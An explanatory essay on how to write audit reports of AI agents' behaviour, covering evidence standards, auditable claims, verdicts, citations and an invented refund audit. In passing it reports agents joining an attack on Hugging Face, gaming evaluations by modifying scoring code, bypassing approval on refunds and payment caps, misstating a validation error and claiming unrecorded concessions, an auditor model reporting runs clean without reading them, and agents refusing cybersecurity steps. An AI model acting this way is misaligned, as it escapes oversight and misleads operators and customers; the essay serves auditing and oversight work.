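# What an audit report on AI agent behaviour must contain

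## What is an audit report on an AI agent, and what would make it sufficient?

An audit report on an AI agent is a written account, for people who did not watch the agent, of what it did and whether it kept to a stated rule. The agent might pay refunds, edit a company's code or send email on a lawyer's behalf. Later, its operator (the organisation that runs it), a customer or a regulator may want to know whether it paid out money without permission or sent a file to the wrong address. Most of these people will act on the report without ever opening the raw records. In July 2026, for example, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Three outside researchers later pieced together what happened from some 1,300 transcripts and a dump of the agents' messages (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,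 reasoning and collaboration*).

### Agents, runs and transcripts

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model joined to software, called the harness, that lets the text have effects, such as looking up an order or moving money. The harness gives the model its instructions, finds any request to use a tool in the model's output, carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. Each request, known as a tool call, consists of a tool's name and the values to use, for instance "issue refund, order 5512, £140". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats the model and harness together as the thing under evaluation. The harness also matters to an auditor because it usually writes the log.

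A run is one agent's work on one task, from its first instruction to its end. In an invented example, a customer writes to a customer-service agent that a coffee machine arrived broken. The model requests the order, and the harness fetches it from the database. The model then looks up the refund policy, asks a supervisor for approval, requests a refund of £140 and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The transcript of the run contains the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned and, if the harness keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

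Other records of the same run may exist elsewhere, such as the payment system's ledger or a supervisor's approval stored in a third system. An auditor needs them because a transcript can end with a false statement. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. A flight-booking agent's last message may say that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

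Transcripts and logs also vary in how much they record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a log that lists a call to a database but omits the query and the returned data, so an auditor can see that the agent used the database but not why. In another of the paper's examples, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent tries again with different content, and a person approves the second version. If the log keeps only the email that was sent, nobody can later tell whether it passed the check the first time or was a retry that got around the policy.

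### How an audit differs from monitoring and from testing

For Nian and colleagues, auditing means reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Auditors do this after the agent has acted, whereas live monitoring is meant to catch trouble while the agent works, in time to stop it. Aegis, a firewall for agents built by some of the same researchers, intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. A firewall like this could hold the £140 refund until the supervisor answers.

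Nian and colleagues argue that an audit is still necessary even with a good enough gate, because a month later someone may ask why the gate let a payment through, or who overrode it, and the answer has to come from a record. The dashboards engineers use to follow their agents don't replace an audit either. A dashboard can list every prompt and every tool and still omit the approvals, and the question about refunds depends on those approvals. Monitoring does help the auditor, because a gate that checks each call can also record what it checked.

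Unlike an audit report, a capability test is designed to answer what Anthropic phrases as "What can this agent do well?" The tester writes the tasks, defines success and runs each task several times, because an agent's behaviour varies between attempts. In one of Anthropic's examples, graders check, among other things, that the agent verified a customer's identity, processed a refund of no more than 100 and sent a confirmation. An agent could pass that test on every attempt and still pay unapproved refunds the following week, when it is dealing with real customers and a supervisor who is slow to reply. Configuration files have the same limitation. They can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

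An audit starts from a claim about an agent's real runs, such as "a person approved every refund above £100". It ends with a verdict on whether the records support the claim, contradict it or are not enough to decide it.

### Enough evidence, and good enough evidence

Financial auditors have long had terms for judging whether they have enough evidence, and these carry over well to audits of AI agents. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023), the Irish regulator IAASA's edition of ISA 500, requires auditors to obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on whether it is relevant to the conclusion and whether the auditor can trust it. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is better, but more evidence may not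 make up for poor quality.

That last point matters especially for agents, because a harness can produce logs in almost any volume. If a harness never logs failed tool calls, an auditor learns no more about those failures from ten thousand transcripts than from a hundred. Or suppose the auditor wants to know whether a supervisor approved a refund, and the transcript contains the agent's own message "supervisor has approved". The message is relevant but weak evidence, since the agent could have produced it without any approval. An entry in a system that only supervisors can write to would be stronger evidence than any number of such messages.

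Several details of ISA 500 apply closely to audits of AI agents. According to IAASA, the reliability of evidence depends on its source, and agreement between different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually. When the audited organisation produced the information, the auditor has to establish that it is accurate and complete enough for the purpose. Most agent logs fall into this class, because the operator's own software writes them. Asking people questions is ordinarily not enough to show that no material error exists, and it is hard to see why asking the agent would work better. The auditor may also have to ask the organisation to keep electronic information, because some of it cannot be retrieved after a certain period.

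Payments illustrate why the source matters. Companies commonly have one person approve a payment and another make it, with a separate record of the approval. Zhao points out that this separation is often lost with agents, because the agent records its own approvals.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising the international standard and is taking comments on its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) until 15 December 2026. According to the Australian standard-setter AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas the current standard only requires them to consider both. The draft would list accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability. It would also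 treat information as audit evidence only once the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. An agent's logs would therefore not count as audit evidence merely because the auditor had obtained all of them.

Under ISA 500, whether the evidence is enough remains a matter of professional judgement. *Audit evidence*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ACCA, says audit evidence will be persuasive rather than conclusive.

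### When the report itself is sufficient

An audit report on an AI agent is sufficient when a reader who was not present can tell what the auditor concluded, what evidence supports the conclusion, which part of the activity it covers, how confident the auditor is, and what a person must still decide. ISA 500 applies the words "sufficient" and "appropriate" to the auditor's evidence. The report needs a separate test because an auditor can have excellent evidence and still write a report that doesn't show it.

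A report can pass this test even if it concludes little. If half the logs are missing, a report that states which half, and which questions this leaves open, lets readers judge how far to rely on its findings. That makes it more useful than a confident report that doesn't mention the gap.

Four contents do the work:

- **Findings tied to evidence.** Each conclusion comes with a pointer to the exact place in a record that establishes it.
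- **An account of what was not inspected.** The auditor states which activity left no record, which records never arrived and which ones nobody read.
- **Stated uncertainty.** The auditor gives the margin by which a conclusion could be wrong, and the reasons.
- **A route to a human.** For each case that the audit could not settle, a person receives a definite question and the material needed to answer it.

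The last item has a counterpart for the audit as a whole. Under the protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), AI systems may generate hypotheses and evidence, but a named human with the authority to withhold the audit opinion must issue it.

How much detail each part of the report needs depends on the decision the reader faces. An operator who wants to repair a fault may need only one run that shows it, for example one in which the agent paid before the approval arrived, with the harness version and the step where things went wrong. If the suspicion turns out to be mistaken, the engineers have lost an afternoon. A regulator deciding on a sanction has to know how widespread the violations were, which version of the policy applied on the day, whether anyone outside the operator's control kept a record, and what evidence contradicts the finding. A mistake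 here means punishing an innocent firm or missing a real violation. Even with a solid finding, the regulator has more to assess, because Zhao notes that a verdict on a stated policy does not by itself decide legal compliance or liability.

So the same report can be sufficient for the engineers and useless to the regulator. Financial reporting has less of this problem because its readership is fairly settled. The IAASB describes the users of audited accounts as investors, analysts, lenders and other creditors, who rely on them to decide where to put resources. Reports on agents have neither an agreed readership nor an agreed threshold for sufficiency. Nian and colleagues expect that what counts as "good enough" will vary with the risk, the regulatory context and the policies at issue, and they leave open how to set the level. An auditor can at least name the decision the report is meant for,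 so that readers with a different decision to make know it may not be sufficient for them.

Compare all this with an invented report of two lines:

> We reviewed the logs.
> We found no serious problems.

The reader cannot know which logs these were, who wrote them, or whether they covered every run or only the runs whose logs survived. "Reviewed" could mean that a person read every transcript in full, that a person opened twenty of them, or that a program searched for the word "error". The report doesn't tie "serious" to any rule, so an unapproved refund of £140 may or may not have counted. "Found no" is the worst problem, because it would be just as true if the auditor had no way of seeing a problem. If some cases stayed open, the report leaves them out, so nobody can re-examine them. Even if both lines are honest, an operator could not use them to fix anything, and a regulator could neither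 act on them nor safely close the file.

### An invented example: the refund audit

The following audit is invented. A company uses an agent of the kind described above to handle refunds, and its policy requires a person to approve any refund above £100 before the agent pays it. The payment system keeps a ledger of what the company paid, approvals go into a separate approval log, and the harness writes the agent log, which contains the transcript of each run. An approval entry gives the customer and the amount but not the ledger's payment number, so matching a refund to its approval usually requires reading the transcript.

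The auditor tests the claim that, in one particular month, a person approved every refund above £100 before the agent paid it. There are too many transcripts for people to read them all, so the auditor uses an AI reader, a model that reads the transcripts and flags runs that look like violations. People then read every flagged run and a random sample of the rest.

| Runs in the invented refund audit | Number | What the auditor did and found |
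|---|---|---|
| Refunds above £100 in the payment ledger, one per run | 20,000 | Took the month's total from the ledger |
| Runs whose agent log survives | 19,400 | Had the AI reader screen all of them |
| Runs that the AI reader flagged | 400 | People read all 400: 180 violations, 200 cleared, 20 undecidable |
| Runs that the AI reader did not flag | 19,000 | People read a random 600 and found 3 violations |

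The 20 runs are undecidable because one hour of the approval log is missing. A supervisor may or may not have approved those refunds during that hour, and the surviving records would look the same either way.

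## What must be settled before the auditor can reach a verdict?

In the invented refund audit, the auditor sorts runs into violations, cleared runs and undecidable ones. Whether a refund is a violation depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the agent, such as which version of the refund policy applied that day and what counts as an approval. An auditor who makes these choices after reading the logs can favour the ones that give a tidier result, even without meaning to.

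### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao therefore wants four things fixed before any verdict, and calls a claim about an agent "auditable" once it specifies them:

1. the policy, including its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the decision rule, which says what evidence leads to which verdict

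The version matters because a company might raise its approval limit from £100 to £200 mid-month. A £140 refund without approval would then be a violation before the change but not after it. Naming the writers shows readers which records came from the agent's own software. Zhao adapts the list from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of historical financial information. Before accepting a job under it, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence can be obtained.

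The claim "Our agent is safe" fails on all four counts. It specifies no policy, so nobody can tell which actions would be unsafe. It could cover last month's refunds or everything the agent will ever do. It also specifies no records and no decision rule, so no evidence could settle whether it is true. If the agent paid £5,000 to a fraudster, the operator could reply that one bad payment in a million is still safe.

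*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) offers an alternative to the way *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* writes down a claim. Its form lists a property, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions, the threat it addresses and a limitation, which states what the claim does not establish. The limitation is worth borrowing. In the paper's example, a digital fingerprint lodged with an outside party can show that an approval record still matches the version that was fingerprinted, but not that the approver understood the consequences. Zhao's own worksheet has a similar line for whatever stays "out of reach".

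### The three verdicts

Most audit claims about agents say that every action of some kind met a policy. For a claim like this, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the required records establish that an authenticated action within the claim's scope violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period.
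- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither condition holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

An auditor needs much less evidence to contradict a claim than to support it. To contradict "a person approved every refund above £100", the auditor needs one genuine payment above that amount and a complete approval log with no approval for it. The verdict would stand even if half of the other records were missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for all 20,000 refunds and show that there were no others. An agent's own log can't show this, because it would look the same if a payment had never been logged.

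I expect "supported" to be a rare verdict for a busy agent, and readers should be suspicious if it is based only on the agent's log.

### One claim about emails and four sets of records

Zhao works through an example about a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The records were invented for teaching and no agent ran, so the example illustrates the rule but doesn't show how often real records would permit a verdict.

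The firm says that "a person approves every external email". Its policy, P-7, applies to external emails with attachments. Before the agent sends one, a signed-in person must approve a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does). The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. The relevant records are the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

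The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's original claim. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. An audit report should include both versions, or readers will assume the auditor tested the broader one.

In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's settings, which let the agent email any domain and include an approval step. The auditor can't decide whether the claim about March is true, because the settings contain no record of any email.

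**State B: three matching records.** For one email, the server logged a user approving a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a delivery at 10:02:15. Both entries match the agent's log on the recipient and the file. This email met P-7, but the March claim still lacks support until the auditor has matched every other delivery.

**State C: a confirmation without a grant.** Another email went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface but names no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the period in which a grant could have existed, contains none that covers it. This contradicts the March claim. The user may well have wanted to send the email, and the verdict does not rule that out. But the confirmation shows only that the interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account, and P-7 requires a grant.

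In **State D**, the agent's log entry for a third email records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. The verdict on this email is therefore undecidable.

### Why a missing record is not a violation

In both State C and State D, the auditor searches for a grant and finds none. The log that should contain the grant is complete in State C, but in State D the grant could have been in the lost hour. Zhao says that reporting a violation in State D would be an error, because the grant may have existed even though the record doesn't show it. The same applies to the 20 undecidable refunds in the invented audit. Calling them violations would blame the agent, and perhaps a supervisor who did approve them, for a storage fault.

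Counting them as compliant would be just as wrong. *Operational Identity* (2026), which also uses a three-valued audit verdict, warns that if auditors reported "could not decide" and "passed" under one heading, a system nobody could examine would look compliant.

If lost logs never count as violations, an operator with something to hide benefits from losing them. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the record doesn't show what happened, and whether such a gap should ever count as a violation, but does tell auditors to report a lost log as a separate record-keeping finding. I think a policy can go further and require the operator to keep the approval log for, say, two years. Losing the log then violates that policy, and the auditor can say so without guessing what was in it. A person still needs to look at the undecidable refunds.

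### What the records have to contain

Zhao's three verdicts extend an earlier framework by Nian and colleagues for judging single actions. That framework has five dimensions, each corresponding to a question the auditor must answer. The gaps in the right-hand column are invented.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | A gap that would damage the refund audit |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a refund without its amount |
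| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a supervisor refused the first request |
| Policy checkability | Can the record decide compliance? | Approval entries carry no time |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that paid, but not the agent that told it to |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | The refunds team can edit approvals without leaving a trace |

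Each dimension can fail while the others hold, and a good score on one measure can be misleading. A log can list actions without their details, as with the database call, so Nian and colleagues measure actions and details separately. They also use two measures for context, because a log that covers 90% of a run's phases may have lost a single step or a thousand. The framework is still mostly an argument. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any one system along all five dimensions, that their evidence comes from their own tools, and that they have no formal proof that five is the right number.

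For an auditor about to write a decision rule, the most useful part is a proposition about when a policy can be checked. Suppose that deciding a policy requires a set of fields *F*. If even one of those fields is missing from every entry that could bear on the policy, the policy is undecidable from that record. This follows from the definition of decidability, which requires the fields recovered from all the relevant entries together to include the whole of *F*.

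If the approval system recorded who approved each refund but not when, the auditor could not apply the test "approved before payment" to any approved refund that month. An auditor can find this gap in an afternoon, before reading any transcripts, by comparing the fields the decision rule requires with the fields in the logs.

Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strong, because an auditor can identify a violation without a timestamp if a complete approval log has no entry for a refund. It works better as a warning about when an auditor can conclude that an action complied.

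A field can also be present but contain nothing useful. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out that the definition of an auditable claim does not specify what the record of an individual decision, such as one approval, must contain. In tests on synthetic records, a standard format check accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty.

### Rules about meaning

A lookup can settle whether the agent followed the rules discussed so far, because the approval is either there or it isn't. Company policies also contain rules like "the agent discloses nothing that identifies the customer". An auditor could have the full text of every email and still not know whether "the retired judge in Whitby who sent back a coffee machine" identifies someone, because the auditor has no fixed procedure for getting from the text to a verdict.

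Zhao lists a rule of this kind as out of reach. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to "structural" policies, which a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly limits its test of whether a record can answer a legal question to yes-or-no facts about particular events, which leaves out properties such as fairness.

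One response is to break the rule into parts. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, uses the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. An auditor can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps, so only "material" needs judgement. Much of a policy may be checkable in this way. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, wrote 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking agent and found fixed checks for 16 of them. One of the other four was about whether the customer had explicitly confirmed. Even a rule about approval can therefore require interpretation if the approval is a sentence in a chat.

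Somebody has to sort the checkable conditions from those that need judgement, and language models often disagree about which are which in regulatory text. Rhodes tested four models on 832 conditions from six collections of rules and instructions, including the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. He measured their agreement with kappa, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Pairs of models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, but only 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. On a set of operating rules for an agent, all four models erred towards calling conditions checkable, and did so for between 29% and 71% of the conditions that need judgement. This error is dangerous because a fixed check then passes conduct that nobody has assessed. A language model supplied the reference labels for the real rules, so I wouldn't put much weight on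 the exact error rates, but the disagreement between the models doesn't depend on those labels. Rhodes is mainly worried about systems that must sort rules while an agent is running. An auditor has more time, and can have a person sort the conditions while writing the claim.

An auditor can't avoid the problem by giving an AI judge the whole transcript and asking whether the agent behaved properly. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents could change airline or shop records. Human annotators confirmed 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation when it should have refused. One AI judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when it was given the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most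 of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

A simple rule caught all 11 without using a model. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. The comparison gives the rule an advantage, because the benchmark specified which tasks called for a change, and a real auditor would have to work that out from the policy. Still, the result is a good reason to check events wherever a rule can be stated in terms of events.

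If a claim still needs judgement, the auditor can specify in the decision rule how to make that judgement. For example, two people might check each email against a written list of identifying details and count any email they disagree on as undecidable. This makes the claim auditable, but changes it to "no email contained anything on this list". The report should state that claim, not that the agent disclosed nothing identifying.

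### Investigations that start without a claim

Sometimes nobody knows in advance what to claim. People investigating an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, for example, start by asking what happened. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that agents have modified evaluation code and exploited scoring bugs in ways designers did not foresee. A list of claims written beforehand would probably have missed these behaviours too.

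An auditor can explore the logs for leads and then turn a lead into a claim. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend starting with a broad question, reading some logs and then narrowing the question to something with measurable signals. In their example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks. When they read low-scoring transcripts, they found several in which the agent had declined key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. This gave them good reason to think that refusals were affecting the results, but no reliable count. They say that exploration alone is not enough for rigorous evidence, and their next step is to ask specifically whether refusals caused the failures.

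Readers need to know whether each analysis tests a hypothesis or only generates one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) has researchers declare this, and fix the decision rule in advance for analyses that test a hypothesis. *Transect* (2026) labels its analysis well. It calls its case study of how an agent spent its effort on a long research task "descriptive rather than confirmatory" and lists what the study does not establish, including the agent's research ability.

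In the invented refund audit, suppose the auditor notices in the payment ledger that some customers received two £90 refunds for the same order, minutes apart. Neither refund is above £100, so neither falls under the claim, but the agent may be splitting payments in a way that avoids approval. To turn this lead into a claim, the auditor has to say how close together two refunds must be to count as a split payment, whether the policy in force covers combined amounts, and which records would show an innocent reason, such as two broken items in one order.

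To show that a single violation occurred, the auditor can test the claim on the same month that suggested it. A genuine split payment that breaks the policy contradicts "this never happens", however the auditor found it. Kirgis and colleagues likewise say that a small number of identified incidents may be all that a safety analysis needs. The choice of month matters a great deal for estimating how common the practice is, because the auditor picked this month after seeing something odd in it. A different month would give a fairer estimate.

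Exploration can find problems nobody had thought of, but it can't show that none remain, whatever anyone later claims.

### The refund claim and its verdict

The operator in the invented audit would probably say that "a person approves every large refund". In auditable form, with invented details filled in, this becomes:

| Element | The refund claim (invented) |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 4: a person must approve any refund above £100 before the agent pays it |
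| Actions and period | Every refund above £100 that the agent paid from 1 to 30 June 2026 |
| Records and writers | Payment ledger (payment system); approval log (approval system, where supervisors sign in); agent log (harness) |
| Decision rule | A refund complies if a supervisor approved that customer's refund, for at least the amount paid, after the agent asked and before it paid. It is a violation if the approval log is complete for that interval and holds no such approval. Otherwise it is undecidable |
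| Out of reach | Whether the supervisor read the case before approving it |

The phrase "after the agent asked" is there to limit how many runs the missing hour in the approval log puts in doubt. With that phrase, the gap affects only refunds for which part of the time between request and payment fell within the missing hour. Otherwise, a supervisor could in principle have approved any later refund during that hour, which would put far more than 20 runs in doubt.

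The verdict is **contradicted**. People confirmed 183 violations, including 3 from the random sample, and one would have been enough to contradict the claim. The 20 runs from the missing hour remain undecidable and don't affect the verdict. With no confirmed violations, the claim would have been undecidable rather than supported, because those 20 runs are undecidable, another 600 have no surviving agent log, and no person read 18,400 of the runs that the AI reader did not flag.

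The verdict would be "contradicted" whether there was one violation or ten thousand. Zhao deliberately leaves aside materiality, meaning how large a failure must be to matter, so the report has to put the count next to the verdict. The operator might object that no claim about "every" refund could hold in a month with 20,000 refunds. The policy does say "any refund", but the operator could ask for an additional claim that a person approved at least 99.9% of them. That claim would also be contradicted, because it allows only 20 violations and the auditor has already found 183.

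## When does a cited record support a finding?

The verdict on the refund claim is based on 183 violations. A reader should be able to check any of them without searching 19,400 transcripts, by following a pointer called an evidence reference.

Suppose one of the 183 findings is that on 11 June the agent paid a £165 refund on order 7730 without approval. An auditor in a hurry might cite the evidence like this:

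| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Run | R-08841 |
| Step | 9, a tool call |
| Quoted words or values | "issue refund, order 7730, £165" |
| Who wrote the record | The harness wrote the log; the quoted words are the model's output |
| Fingerprint of the file | SHA-256 hash beginning 7c1e |
| Part of the finding it supports | The agent paid the refund without approval |

Readers can use the run and step to find the cited record, and the quotation to notice if the step number is wrong. The fingerprint lets them check that they have the same file as the auditor, which matters if the operator exports the log again and the step numbers shift. The fingerprint can't show that the log was accurate.

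The entry for the writer has two parts because a transcript mixes words from several people and programs. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models read the records of coding agents and quoted the passages behind their answers. A program then labelled each passage as the agent's own words, tool output that the harness had recorded, or material from outside the harness. Human annotators agreed with the program on 82 of 100 sampled passages. It makes sense to leave this labelling to a program, since the models overestimated how much of their evidence went beyond the agent's own words.

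Auditors may skip the last field because the connection seems obvious to them. Brandes looked at 25 statements in which online platforms gave the EU their reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked, but auditors could easily make the same omission in their reports.

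### Resolving and supporting

A reference resolves if the cited file exists, the file contains the cited step, and the step contains the quoted words. A reference supports a finding if what it points to establishes the finding, or the part of the finding that the auditor cites it for.

The reference for order 7730 leads to an existing record, but that record doesn't support the finding. Step 9 shows that the model requested a refund, but the payment system may have rejected the request, or a supervisor may have approved it at step 8. The finding could still be true, but a reader can't tell from this reference.

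A program that checks whether references resolve is worth running. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the share of citations that quoted text found nowhere in the material was 4%, 7% and 15% for the three models.

Checking whether a cited record supports a finding requires reading the cited passage. In a small pilot described in *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026), a reviewer compared 28 citations with excerpts from the sources they credited. All 28 had a source passage to inspect, but only eight had full support, while eight had partial support and twelve had none. The pilot had too few citations and reviewers to estimate a general rate, but it shows that a citation can lead to a real passage that doesn't support the claim.

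Partial support is common enough to need its own label. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) grades the support for an agent's claims as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Support is weak if related evidence exists but the decisive link is partial, implicit or unchecked. On this scale, step 9's support is weak for "the agent paid" and missing for "without approval". Grading each part of a finding separately shows which part needs more work.

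Language models can help with the support test but aren't reliable enough to do it alone. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026), an AI agent classified how evidence related to 2,335 claims from three fact-checking collections. It was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. The paper's workflow returns a claim to its author if the evidence is missing, mixed or contradictory. It returned 1,270 of 1,435 such claims, missing about one in nine, and wrongly returned 295 of 900 claims that had good support. None of these claims were about agent logs, so accuracy on those may be higher or lower.

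Even a reference that passes both tests depends on the record being true. As Brandes points out, a false record passes every mechanical check.

### The EAIR certificate

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) builds both tests into an audit procedure. The paper simulates five company workflows in which several agents work together. In one, each customer-service agent can give a customer up to $20 without approval. Company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforces the cap.

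An AI reader, which Ma and colleagues call the Auditor Agent, then receives the record of a run. It gets the messages, tool calls, results and final documents, along with the company's policies and permissions. It doesn't get the simulation's source code or the label that gives the correct answer. For each failure it reports, it must complete a certificate containing:

- the boundary between agents where the rule failed, such as a handoff or a series of payments by different agents
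- the path from the first anomalous step through the rest of the run
- the material violation, meaning the company rule that no longer held at the end
- the cited steps, each with its identifier, the connection between agents it belongs to, and a verbatim quotation of up to 300 characters
- a repair plan

A program checks the certificate first. It rejects the report if a required field is missing, a citation doesn't resolve or a quotation doesn't appear word for word in the cited step. It also rejects a "clean" report that gives no rationale. A separate assessment then determines whether the cited steps establish the violation, the boundary's contribution to it and its material effect.

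Ma and colleagues count a finding as supported only if it passes both checks. If the report identifies a possible problem but doesn't establish the material violation, they keep the finding as a lead.

The support check has to consider a finding's citations together. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already brought a customer to the $40 cap. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the service-recovery agent then read the new total and paid $15. Each payment was within the $20 limit for a single payment, so a citation to any one of them would resolve without showing a violation. The five payments and the policy together establish that the agents exceeded the cap by $25.

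In another run, an assistant hit an error in an internal validation check and presented it as a requirement of the company's security process. Ma and colleagues found the misstatement in the record but no material effect, so they classed the case as a lead. An audit report should list leads separately from findings and describe the evidence needed to settle each one. Otherwise readers may mistake leads for violations or never learn of them.

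### What the EAIR experiment measured

Ma and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 runs they had held back. The failure that the simulation was built to provoke occurred in 44 of them, and the Auditor Agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged all 44. It filed 81 findings, 80 of which had citations that resolved. With a simple free-text prompt, the same model filed 87 findings, only 42 of which had citations that resolved.

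| Model and procedure | Flagged, of 44 runs with the target failure | Flagged, of 56 runs without it | Findings | Findings that resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full procedure | 44 | 33 | 81 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full procedure | 44 | 28 | 85 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6, full procedure | 41 | 22 | 73 | 70 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, full procedure | 18 | 10 | 28 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 | 42 | 87 | 42 |

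The 87 free-text findings contained an average of 10.7 quotations each, but only 46 tied their evidence to identifiable steps, so the usual fault was failing to show which step the evidence came from. The full procedure also gave the model search tools and a validator to run before submitting its report, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate. A near-perfect score is also less surprising when a program has already enforced the format.

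A correctly formatted report can still miss failures. Grok followed the required format in 97 of its 100 reports but missed 26 of the 44 target failures. Its traces show that it issued commands to inspect the record, then reported the run as clean without waiting for the output.

Many of the 33 flagged runs without the target failure contained some other problem, so counting them all as false alarms, a rate of 59%, would be misleading. Sixteen came from a single workflow that tends to lose track of who reviewed a contract. In another run, the payment cap held, but an agent told a customer that certain concessions were in place when no system had any record of them. Ma and colleagues examined four such cases closely, but they chose cases that were easy to trace, so we can't infer from them how many of the remaining flags were sound.

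Ma and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, check whether the 81 findings were supported. GPT-5 mini did not know which version of the procedure had produced them. It accepted all 81, a total the paper reports only in two parts. It judged that the Auditor Agent had identified the target failure, with adequate evidence, in all 44 runs where that failure occurred, and it accepted all 37 findings it reviewed from the other runs. A reviewer that accepts everything may be lenient, and giving it findings known to be bad would test this.

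The system's developers did some of this reading in a later round. After repairing the workflows, they audited 100 new runs, which produced 30 findings outside the target failures. They judged 28 to be real risks or operational failures and demoted two to leads. That is encouraging, although they were assessing their own system. The experiment gives much firmer evidence about whether citations resolve than about whether they support the findings, and a figure like "98.8% resolvable" does not measure how many findings are correct.

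The Auditor Agent also had a map of which agents had exchanged what. It found the 44 target failures both with a plain version of the map and without one, but used 21.9% fewer input tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the map. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a similar tool that builds a graph linking an agent's claims to records of its session, and calls the graph an aid to review that does not replace the source evidence. An audit report should likewise cite the original step, even if the auditor used a map to find it.

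### Missing context and contrary evidence

An exact quotation can still mislead. Ma and colleagues also ran their Auditor Agent on 100 logs from other researchers' agent systems. One finding concerned a software-repair agent that couldn't run a test because a library was missing. The agent reported this and added the output it predicted. A second agent mistook the prediction for a real result and declared the repair verified. An auditor who quoted only the predicted output would repeat the mistake, even though the citation would lead to a real record.

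The auditor can prevent this by quoting enough of the surrounding text to show what the passage means. If the supervisor wrote "approved once the customer returns the machine", quoting only "approved" leaves out the condition. Redaction can also remove such context, which is a problem for the redacted quotations in the report on the Hugging Face attack.

Summaries are a particularly risky source of quotations. One of the simulated workflows begins with a finance manager who is personally inclined to support a discount that nobody has yet approved. In 137 of 146 cases, the first agent's summary misstated how tentative that support was. An auditor who uses an AI reader to condense long logs should check the original record before quoting anything.

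Contrary evidence also needs a citation. In one run of the discount workflow, the approver confirmed the discount directly to the account owner. Two steps later, a summary from another agent still read "The committee has not yet been engaged." An auditor who cited only the summary would quote it accurately but wrongly conclude that nobody had approved the discount.

To guard against this, the auditor should look for evidence against the finding, cite any that turns up, and explain why it doesn't change the conclusion. If the auditor can't explain why, the finding should go back to being a lead. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) sets out a report format for an AI auditor of policy texts that requires plausible alternative readings and warnings about claims that readers should not overstate.

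### Findings that something never happened

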